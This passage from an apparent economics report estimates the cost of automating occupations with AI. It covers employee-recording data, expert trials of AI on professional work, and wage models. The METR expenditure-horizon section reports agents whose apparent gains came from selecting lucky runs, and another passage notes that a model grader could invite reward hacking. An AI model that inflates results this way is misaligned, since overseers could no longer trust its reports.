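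No developer would pay that much, so developers would use simulated shops, fewer attempts or the records of real businesses, even though the model would learn less. They might also wait for models that learn from fewer examples. Hilton expected these occupations to lag by several years, and the cost of automating them is the least likely to resemble that of automating mathematics.

Costs could also fall, because employers already pay millions of people to do the work that AI developers want to copy. A company that records its staff gets examples of real work without paying anyone extra to produce them. Mechanize estimated a large RL run at 53 million hours of human task-time. An employer with 26,000 office workers would record about that many hours in a year. Those hours would be worth about $9 billion if they were divided into eight-hour records and sold at the roughly $1,400 that Chinese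 developers pay for a record of a complete piece of work.

The true value would be much lower. Most working days resemble each other, and a supplier selling 6.6 million records couldn't get $1,400 for each. A recording also lacks the written instruction and grader that a training task needs. A person or a model still has to work out what the employee was trying to do and whether it went well. Without that, a developer can use recordings to train a model to imitate people, but can't tell which of the model's own attempts are better. Keystrokes also show what someone did but rarely why, so the recordings leave out much of the tacit knowledge.

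Meta has made the best-known attempt. In April 2026 it told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots under its Model Capability Initiative. The company said that to help with everyday tasks, models needed real examples of how people use computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Bosworth told an employee that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. That same week, Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, or roughly 8,000 people.

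More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. By early June Meta was letting staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. It suspended the programme later that month. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) attributes the suspension to sensitive data left exposed, and Token Runner reports that more employees could see the recordings than Meta had intended. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended, and by then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures.

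Accounts of whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings contradict each other, so the episode is little evidence of how useful they are. It does show that a company has to secure even the data it gets for free, since a screenshot can contain customers' details, unreleased products or private messages. Other employers may find recording easier to introduce, since many already monitor their workers' productivity and communications (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026). But monitoring people's work is different from using it to train a possible replacement. Meta has said that if the programme returns, taking part will be optional. The employees who decline may well be those who think their jobs are most at risk, and a developer would most need to record their work.

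## Trials of AI against professionals on complete work, and the cost of running it

The calculations so far assume that a model trained on an occupation's tasks will produce work that an employer accepts. Several groups have tested this by assigning AI complete professional projects and asking experienced people to judge the results. The first acceptance rates they reported ranged from 2.5% to 60%. The groups chose different work, supplied different amounts of context and applied different standards.

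### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. These come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of all American pay.

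Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled AI and human versions. These experts could sometimes guess which versions were written by AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

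Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That model is more than a year old, and OpenAI's successive models had improved steadily on the test, so current models would very likely score higher.

Judging such work takes a lot of expert time. Each model's score rests on nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. If graders handled one model at a time, the 1,980 comparisons would take about one person's working year. OpenAI therefore trained a model to grade. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough score, but using this grader in RL would risk reward hacking.

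Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert could save by trying the AI first and doing the work by hand if the result wasn't good enough. With a single attempt, the expert's expected time is

> expected hours = review time + (1 − p) × hours to do the task by hand

where p is the chance that the expert accepts the AI's version. Suppose reviewing takes one hour and the expert accepts 47.6% of the results. A seven-hour task then takes 4.7 hours on average, a saving of a third. The expert saves time whenever p is above one in seven, or 14%. A model can therefore be useful long before it can replace anyone.

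### The Remote Labor Index

The results were much worse on freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on Upwork who sold samples of their past work. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, data analysis and video production. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

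Evaluators compared the AI's version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed scoring criteria but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. The best agent of 2025 produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which is about what chance would produce when nearly every project is rejected. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The low score probably doesn't depend much on borderline judgements, but the agreement rate is not enough to show that.

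At an acceptance rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first could waste time. If a client spent an hour reviewing each attempt at a 28.9-hour project, the acceptance rate would have to exceed 3.5% to save time overall. But a client can reject an unfinished video or a broken file in minutes, so the time lost would usually be small.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure that includes running costs, called "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. The human versions cost $143,991 in total. If an AI could complete $5,000 worth of these projects for $500, the client would save $4,500 and autoflation would be about 3%. An AI that completed the same projects for $6,000 would add nothing to autoflation, even if its work was excellent, because the human versions would be cheaper.

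### How success changes with the length of a task

If AI did badly on freelance projects simply because they were long, its success should fall quickly as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tested this on 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET. Workers with relevant experience evaluated answers from 41 language models more than 60,000 times, scoring each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

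The models reached that standard 60% of the time. Success fell by about 6.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the time a person would need. It fell much faster in METR's tests, which are mostly of software and research tasks. The next table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on 63% of one-hour tasks, the rate given by the O\*NET study's fitted curve.

| Human time | Success with the O\*NET slope | Success with METR's slope |
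|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

If METR's slope is right, models improve suddenly at tasks of a particular length and workers have little warning of automation, whereas the gentler slope means models improve at short and long tasks at about the same rate. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. If that rate of improvement continues, they will succeed on 88–97% of the tasks by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

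The researchers checked several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the researchers' own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks have definite answers, while many office tasks can be done acceptably in several ways.

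The format may also have helped the models. Every prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. A ten-hour task that fits these limits is probably easier than most ten-hour tasks at work. The workers judged only the text, so they couldn't see whether a plan that looked acceptable would fail when someone carried it out.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters did clearly better than smaller ones on short tasks but only slightly better on long ones. Newer models improved about equally on both. A developer who wants a model to do longer work may therefore gain more from better training than from greater size, though the comparison can't show what developers changed in the newer models.

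### Testing AI on Epoch AI's own work

The most recent trials come from Epoch AI, whose staff gave models some of their own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how, in February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best agents to do his job. The agents failed every task, though he expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI ran a larger trial in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

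Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's grading rubrics. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments.

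The trial also leaves out some of AI's successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that AI can already do, the score can stay low while the share of the job that needs a person shrinks.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. AI had by then proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees.

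Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the outcome suggests that being able to build and run an experiment isn't enough to produce research that specialists accept.

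### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Context the AI received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | Everything in the prompt | A manager could use the answer without edits | 60% on average |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | A full request and reference files | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% for the best model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | A client's brief and input files | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work | 2.5% for the best agent |
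| Hong and colleagues | About what a new employee gets | All the requirements for an employee's work | Every task needed revision or rejection |

The choice of standard alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In the O\*NET study, 60% of a single set of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better than an average worker's. Raising the threshold by two points, from usable to better than average, therefore cuts the success rate by more than half.

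Task length explains only part of the gap between GDPval and the freelance projects. GDPval tasks take an average of seven hours and the freelance projects 28.9 hours. A model that succeeds 47.6% of the time at seven hours would succeed about 44% of the time at 28.9 hours if success fell with length as it did in the O\*NET study, and 32% if it fell as it did in METR's. Both figures are far above the 2.5% measured on the freelance projects. Most of the gap must come from the kind of work and how evaluators judged it. A freelance project can require animation, sound or a three-dimensional model, while the O\*NET study accepted only text.

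The choice of occupations also affects what a score means. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing work by share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are very uneven across the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and law. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it is less suited to estimating the cost of automating many occupations because it leaves out the ordinary work that employs most people.

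Preparing the context also takes human work. Each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews, partly to make sure the request was clear and complete. An employer who wants the same results has to pay someone to write equally thorough instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to find out what the task is, and that models do worse with less context. The trial excluded work that depends on tacit knowledge, company software or talking to other people.

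Of the four trials, Epoch AI's comes closest to testing a whole role, because the models had to find relevant information and choose how to use it. But it covers 11 tasks at one research organisation with its own style and standards, so it gives good reason to doubt that current AI can replace a researcher there, but less reason to doubt that it can replace, say, a bookkeeper.

### How errors add up

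Long projects give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

> 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail at nearly two thirds of projects with 20 steps. With 100 steps, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. To complete a 20-step project 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

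This sum is too pessimistic if the model can find and fix its mistakes. Let e be the error rate at each step and c the share of errors that the model corrects before they do any damage. The chance of finishing n steps is then

> (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

If the model corrects 80% of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and it finishes 82% of the 20-step projects. A programming agent can do this by running tests, and a mathematics agent by using Lean to check each part of a proof. Correcting errors takes extra compute, but usually much less than starting the project again.

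Mistakes aren't independent either. A model may fail repeatedly at one kind of project and almost never at another. In the extreme case, its 95% success rate at each step could mean that it gets every step right in 95% of the 20-step projects, without correcting anything, and every step wrong in the other 5%.

The measurements support this objection. If a ten-hour task were ten independent one-hour tasks, a model with a 63% success rate on each would complete all ten about 1% of the time. The O\*NET curve gives a 57% success rate on a ten-hour task, and even METR's much steeper slope gives 37%. Long tasks evidently don't have proportionally more unrecoverable steps than short ones.

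A model can correct its work only when it recognises that something has gone wrong. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra treated these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own experiment. Every conclusion drawn from that finding would also be wrong, and using more compute to write it up wouldn't help.

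GPT-5 was producing black squares in over half of its PDF files on GDPval, so Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them. The share of attempts in which it checked its output this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The instruction raised the rate at which graders preferred GPT-5's work by five percentage points and required no new training tasks. Estimates that assume every improvement requires extra training leave out gains like these.

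### The price of running a leading model

All this checking and thinking adds to the running cost. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per benchmark task, or about $35 per hour of running time. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour, while a mathematician on average pay who works 2,000 hours a year earns about $65.

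The hourly comparison makes the model look too expensive if it does several hours of human work in those 45 minutes. At $26.54, it would be good value for a seven-hour professional task that it completed reliably, but not for a customer's simple question. Kan and colleagues say that many tasks already aren't worth Fable 5.2's price.

Better models don't always take longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model of that name with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra may not cost less to run, since it may use more expensive chips or OpenAI may charge more per token, but its shorter time reduces delays to the rest of a job.

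### When people become better value

An employer can't tell from average prices when to stop paying for AI and hire a person. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure of this point, called the expenditure horizon. It applies to problems where people and AI agents can both make gradual improvements and the result is a number, such as how long a program takes to run. For each budget, METR compares the improvement from spending it all on an agent with the improvement from spending it all on people. The agent achieves more until the budget reaches the horizon, where the two are equal, and people achieve more beyond it.

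The calculation relies on the agent's returns falling faster than people's. Agents have usually found some improvements quickly and then run out of ideas. METR's researchers compare this to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches, and who does well at first but doesn't double the harvest by going back to the same tree.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors estimated that each further 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounds to about $2,500. Six agents then started from a March 2026 version that trained in 85.56 seconds.

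The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, although some agents spent more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements, so the agents had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At a horizon of $3,000, and a cost of $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time, the agent and the people would each have reduced the time by 1.2%, or about one second.

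The horizon can exceed what it makes sense to spend on an agent. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $1,000 and another 0.2% with the next $2,000, while people achieve 1% for every $2,500. The horizon is $3,000, because that amount buys a 1.2% improvement from either the agent or people. But the best plan is to stop the agent after $1,000 and pay people $500 for the remaining 0.2%, which costs $1,500 in total instead of $3,000. METR therefore proposes a second measure, the cost saving, which it calculates at the point where another dollar spent on the agent achieves only as much as a dollar spent on people.

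The $3,000 figure may not be a general limit on AI. METR based its estimate of the human cost on two interviews, and a language model's estimates of the work behind other contributions roughly support it. METR's set-up was also inefficient. Each agent had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would lower the total cost, though METR's researchers doubt that this would change the horizon much or raise the largest improvement the agents could find.

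The test considers only agents working alone, and a person assisted by an agent might do better than an agent or a person alone. An agent finds less to improve when earlier agents have already worked on the problem, and its result can mislead if its developer has trained it on the same contest. The measure suits problems where progress is steady and results are easy to check, but most office work doesn't have a single number to improve. Newer models have also overtaken all of those in the trial.

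The horizon can also be much longer for other problems. OpenAI spent several million dollars on compute for the Navier–Stokes proof, and its agents were still making useful progress after the first few thousand dollars. If an agent's returns never fell below people's, it would have no expenditure horizon and would be worth using for that kind of work at any budget.

### Whether running costs will stay high

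The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will be a lasting burden. He observed that RL improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, including reasoning and tool use. Unlike training, these longer outputs cost money every time the model does the work. Epoch AI summarised and answered his argument in February 2026.

He also thought that RL was an inefficient way to use compute. In a chart for OpenAI's o1 model, using 100 times as much compute to run the model raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the gain from RL was roughly half as large, matching the gain from running the model with more compute would take two such increases, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much RL compute.

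Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that using more compute on a task is often the cheaper way to improve the result. But it considered the 10,000 figure weak evidence because OpenAI's chart had few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and because RL methods have probably improved since. In one later comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method's results improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one's. If o1's results had improved twice as fast with added RL compute, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would have helped as much as a 100-fold increase in compute at the time of use.

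Epoch AI's main reply was that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, shorten the reasoning and run the models on better chips. The cost of reaching one fixed score on FrontierMath fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general rate at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, work that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

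*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later study, estimates an even faster decline, with the cost of a given level of performance falling by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In one example, quoted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of difficult science questions in January 2025 at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 per question.

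These benchmarks are easier to score than a client's project. Epoch AI warned in its February reply that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem to fail more easily on other tasks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do varied work reliably. The price of an acceptable architectural design or research report could therefore fall more slowly than 13-fold a year.

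Ord and Epoch AI are also partly describing different costs. A payroll clerk's work changes little from year to year, so once a model can do it, the employer benefits from every fall in price. In research, people solve the easy problems and move on to harder ones, so a laboratory that always wants the best available model may pay more over time, even as last year's abilities become almost free. Ord's argument fits research better, and Epoch AI's fits most other occupations.

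If the cost of running Fable 5.2 fell 13-fold a year from $26.54 per task, it would be about $2 after one year and 16 cents after two. For the steadier kind of work, any human checking would then make up nearly all of the cost.

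## Economic models of full and partial automation

The estimates so far, such as those from Li and colleagues' model of computer vision, take today's wages and price of computing as given. That works for a single employer. But if AI took over much of an economy's work, wages and the price of computing would change, and so would the value of the tasks people still did. Economists have built models of these effects. The models show what could make automation stop partway, though they don't estimate the cost of automating any particular occupation.

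### How easily one task can replace another

Most of these models combine the economy's tasks in the same way:

> output = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here y is the amount of each task that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose machines could do half of all tasks in unlimited quantities while the amount of the other half stayed the same. At σ = 0.5, output would only double, because the economy would still need the other tasks. At σ = 2, output would be unlimited.

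Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is below one and call the scarcest tasks "weak links". In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model is no longer usable at that point. These numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over in the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that weak links are the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than its developers do.

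There is little direct evidence on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, which differs from σ because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. That response should make it easier to substitute capital for labour than one task for another, so the estimate is at least consistent with a σ below one. A better test would be to track how employers change their mix of work when AI makes one task much cheaper. AI running costs are falling as much as 13-fold a year, so there should be plenty of cases to study.

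### Data as a by-product of work

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, add the data that AI learns from. In their model, people are equally productive at every task, while a machine's productivity depends on the data available for the task:

> machine productivity = f × data^η

The exponent η, between zero and one, measures the returns to data. At η = 0.2, the value used in the simulations, ten times as much data makes a machine 58% more productive, and doubling its productivity takes 32 times as much. The factor f varies between tasks and might be high where a program can check the results and low where feedback is rare. Each unit of work adds to the data for that task, whether a person or a machine does it, and the data do not depreciate. Firms use a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so people may still do tasks that a machine could do.

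Farboodi and colleagues first assume that data from one task are no help with any other. They prove that machines eventually take over all tasks if

> σ ≤ 1/η

If σ is above a threshold (5 when η = 0.2) and tasks differ enough in how much machines gain from data, people keep some of the tasks forever.

An example shows where the condition comes from. Suppose machines do two tasks with the same f, and the first has 32 times as much data as the second. At η = 0.2, machines are twice as productive at the first task, so it costs half as much. At σ = 2, the economy then does four times as much of the first task as of the second. New data therefore arrive in a ratio of four to one, which is below the existing 32 to one, so the ratio falls. At σ = 6, the economy does 64 times as much of the first task, and the ratio rises. Capital then concentrates on the tasks that already have the most data, and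 machines never become cheap enough to take over the rest.

Workers are less safe when the economy can't do without their tasks, contrary to the usual intuition. If other tasks are a poor substitute for theirs, workers keep doing their tasks and producing the data that machines need to replace them. In that case, wages rise at first and then level off. When σ is above the dividing line and automation stays partial, wages grow without limit.

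Since η is below one, 1/η is above one. If Jones and Tonetti are right that σ is below one, the condition for full automation therefore holds whatever the value of η. In that case the proof requires only that machines keep getting more productive, without limit, as data accumulate, and the formula for productivity is unnecessary.

That assumption is the main reason for the result. Farboodi and colleagues base it on scaling laws, which say that a language model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. They call it a "substantial" assumption that economic productivity is the inverse of this kind of error. Researchers could test it by measuring how much acceptable work a model produces per dollar as its data for one occupation grow. Where nobody can reliably grade the work, more records may eventually stop helping, and the theorem would no longer apply.

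The model also assumes that data come free with the work and that all producers share them. Meta's suspended attempt to record its employees suggests that collecting them isn't so easy. Farboodi and colleagues describe the hiring of experts to write training data as a "cold start" problem, and suggest a variant in which a machine can't do a task at all until its data reach a minimum:

> minimum data = (C ÷ f)^(1/η)

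C measures how hard the task is to start on. At η = 0.2, doubling C raises the minimum 32-fold. Developers buy training tasks partly to reach this minimum, and for hard tasks, reaching it could cost far more than an estimate based on the average price.

### The last tasks

Even when machines eventually do everything, the last part can take extremely long. With a fixed amount of capital and σ below 1/η, the share of tasks that people still do shrinks in proportion to

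> t^(−η/(1 − η))

where t is time. In one simulation, automation slows down only after machines do about 95% of tasks. The next table shows how much the pace after that depends on η.

| Returns to data (η) | Dividing line for σ (1/η) | How many times longer until people's share of tasks halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 161 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

At η = 0.2, if people still did 5% of tasks after 20 years, they would do 2.5% after 320 years. The table's first row uses the exponent for error rates from the computer-vision studies. The inverse of the error rate only roughly approximates productivity, but the table shows why better measurements of η would be valuable.

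These long delays also depend on the assumption that capital is fixed, which is currently wrong, since Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow, machines take over every task by a definite date and output becomes infinite. They prove this only for an economy in which all tasks are alike, so the model doesn't show how long the hardest tasks would remain unautomated if capital grew and tasks differed.

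### When data help with other tasks

The result changes again if data from one task can improve performance on another. Suppose practice at proofs makes a model better at programming, programming makes it better at data analysis, and data analysis makes it better at bookkeeping. Practice at proofs then indirectly helps automate bookkeeping. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually take over every task, for any σ and any η below one, if such chains connect every pair of tasks in both directions, aren't too long, and stay above some minimum strength.

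This makes permanent partial automation look less likely, but it is little help in predicting the timing. In the simulations, when σ is below one, stronger spillovers speed up automation once but don't change its long-run pace. Nobody has measured how strong the spillovers between real occupations are.

Spillovers can even delay automation for some workers. Farboodi and colleagues consider a core of closely related tasks, such as those in software, that contribute little to the rest of the economy. As machines improve at the core tasks, they become more valuable there, which can raise the productivity they need elsewhere before firms move them. By the formula, this happens only if σ is above one. At σ = 2, quadrupling machines' productivity in the core doubles the productivity they need elsewhere. At σ = 0.5, doubling their productivity in the core halves the requirement, because the economy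 then needs more of the other tasks to go with the core's output.

Firms may also automate the wrong tasks first, because nobody pays them for the data their work provides to others. When σ is below 1/η, a planner who cared about future output would at first put more capital than the market does into tasks with little data.

### Compute as a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a world in which AI can already do all valuable work and asks what happens to wages if it needs a lot of compute to do so. For each kind of work,

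> work done = labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If people do 100 hours of a task and an employer buys enough compute to replace another 50, the employer gets 150 hours of work.

The cost of the compute that can replace a worker puts a ceiling on the wage. If the compute that replaces an hour of bookkeeping costs $5, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $5 for that hour. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because each hour a person works frees $5 worth of compute for something else. If the same person can also do work that takes $46 of compute an hour, the ceiling is $46. Because the ceiling depends on the most compute-intensive task a person can do, automating the rest of an occupation needn't permanently lower its members' pay.

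Calculating the ceiling requires an estimate of α. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, an essay with a simple model of the labour market, assumes a number of tokens needed to replace an hour of human work at each of five levels of difficulty. Its author says most of these numbers came from "thin air and intuition". The table converts the token counts into dollars, assuming 10¹⁸ FLOP per million tokens (the top of the essay's range) and an H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 12% of its peak speed.

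| Kind of work | Tokens per hour of human work | Ceiling on the hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | $0.46 |
| Standard | 1 million | $4.60 |
| Complex | 10 million | $46 |
| Expert | 100 million | $460 |
| Frontier | 10 billion | $46,000 |

A mathematician earns about $65 an hour, so AI that could do the whole job would already be cheaper at the "complex" level, but not at the "expert" level. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the highest guess, the "frontier" rate, is much too high for proofs. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof, which would replace only 13 hours of human work at that rate. If the proof would have taken 50 mathematicians a year, the agents used about 1.3 million tokens per hour of human work, close to the guess for standard work.

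Restrepo's ceiling is stable in the long run because he assumes that α eventually stops falling, and his model implies that the price of compute then settles at a constant level. Prices have not settled so far. If the cost of replacing an hour of expert work fell 13-fold a year, a ceiling of $460 would drop to about $35 after one year. To measure the ceiling for a real occupation, researchers would have to count all the compute used to produce an acceptable hour of work, including failed attempts.

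### Why people might keep some of the work

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing and becomes extremely expensive if it doesn't. His examples include energy, food, logistics and science. He calls all other work "supplementary" and suggests it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

People may keep supplementary work even if AI can do it. Suppose replacing an hour of a musician's live performance takes $300 of compute, and audiences will pay $40 for that hour. Automating the performance would waste $260, so the musician keeps the job at $40, which is below the $300 ceiling on the wage. Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute could make up for any missing "human touch". If audiences simply want a person on stage, α is effectively infinite and the wage has no ceiling.

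The split between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want in the future, so it is hard to measure now. If the price of a service kept rising as the economy grew, while its supply hardly increased, that would be one sign that the service is a bottleneck, and developers would have a growing incentive to automate it.

Restrepo also predicts that labour's share of income will fall towards zero, because wages can't rise above their ceilings while the amount of compute and the income from it keep growing.

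### Whether there is enough compute

An employer may be unable to get enough AI even when it is cheaper than a person. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ FLOP per second, but his source dates from 2023. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100 chips for the quarter, with a combined peak speed of 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, more than twice Restrepo's figure for the world.

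The compute that Anthropic's spending would rent is still far too little to replace a large workforce at the guessed rates. Suppose all 155 million American employees did "standard" work for 2,000 hours a year. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per million tokens, replacing them would take about 82 million H100s running all year, 36 times as many as Anthropic's spending would rent. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the bottom of the essay's range, it would take about eight million. Renting 82 million H100s would cost $1.4 trillion a year at today's price, only 13% of what the employees earn, but there wouldn't be enough of them to rent.

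If AI suddenly became able to do all this work, employers would bid up the price of compute. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models such a shortage. At first, compute is so scarce that it earns as much as the labour it replaces, and people still do most of the newly automatable work. As firms add compute, wages fall until people have stopped doing those tasks. After that, more compute raises wages because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and compute no longer earns an unusually high return.

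Restrepo distinguishes two paths to full automation. When compute is scarce, automation is gradual and wages change smoothly. When compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the work, each breakthrough immediately leads to automation, and wages drop suddenly for people who have no other tasks to move to. Mathematical proof has mostly followed the second path, since the search for proofs took little compute once a model could prove the ten theorems of August 2026.

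The essay also concludes that ability matters more than compute. In one of its scenarios, employment in cognitive work is 28% below its starting level by 2030, and compute still isn't the limit. According to the essay, compute would probably hold back replacement only if many extremely valuable tasks needed enormous amounts of it. This argument depends on the guessed token counts and on continued growth in chip supply, so it is stronger for the next decade than for the next year.

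### Whether the hardest tasks have a limit

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a frontier, which moves up the ranking as computing improves. These tasks are much smaller than O\*NET's. For example, teaching economics includes recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and reading students' faces.

The long-run result depends on whether the compute needed for a task has an upper limit. If it does, machines can do every task by a definite date, and wages then fall to what the same amount of capital would earn. *GATE* assumes a limit by setting a level of compute at which automation reaches 100%. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, but their wages keep growing only if automation is slow enough for capital to keep up.

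Korinek and Suh give a formula for the second case. With the values from their simulations, including σ = 0.5, it produces these long-run rates:

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | None |

Long-run wage growth of 18% a year would be far above any historical rate, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. Automation raises wages as long as there is enough capital for the newly automated tasks. Beyond a certain speed, automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks faster than new capital can make those tasks more valuable.

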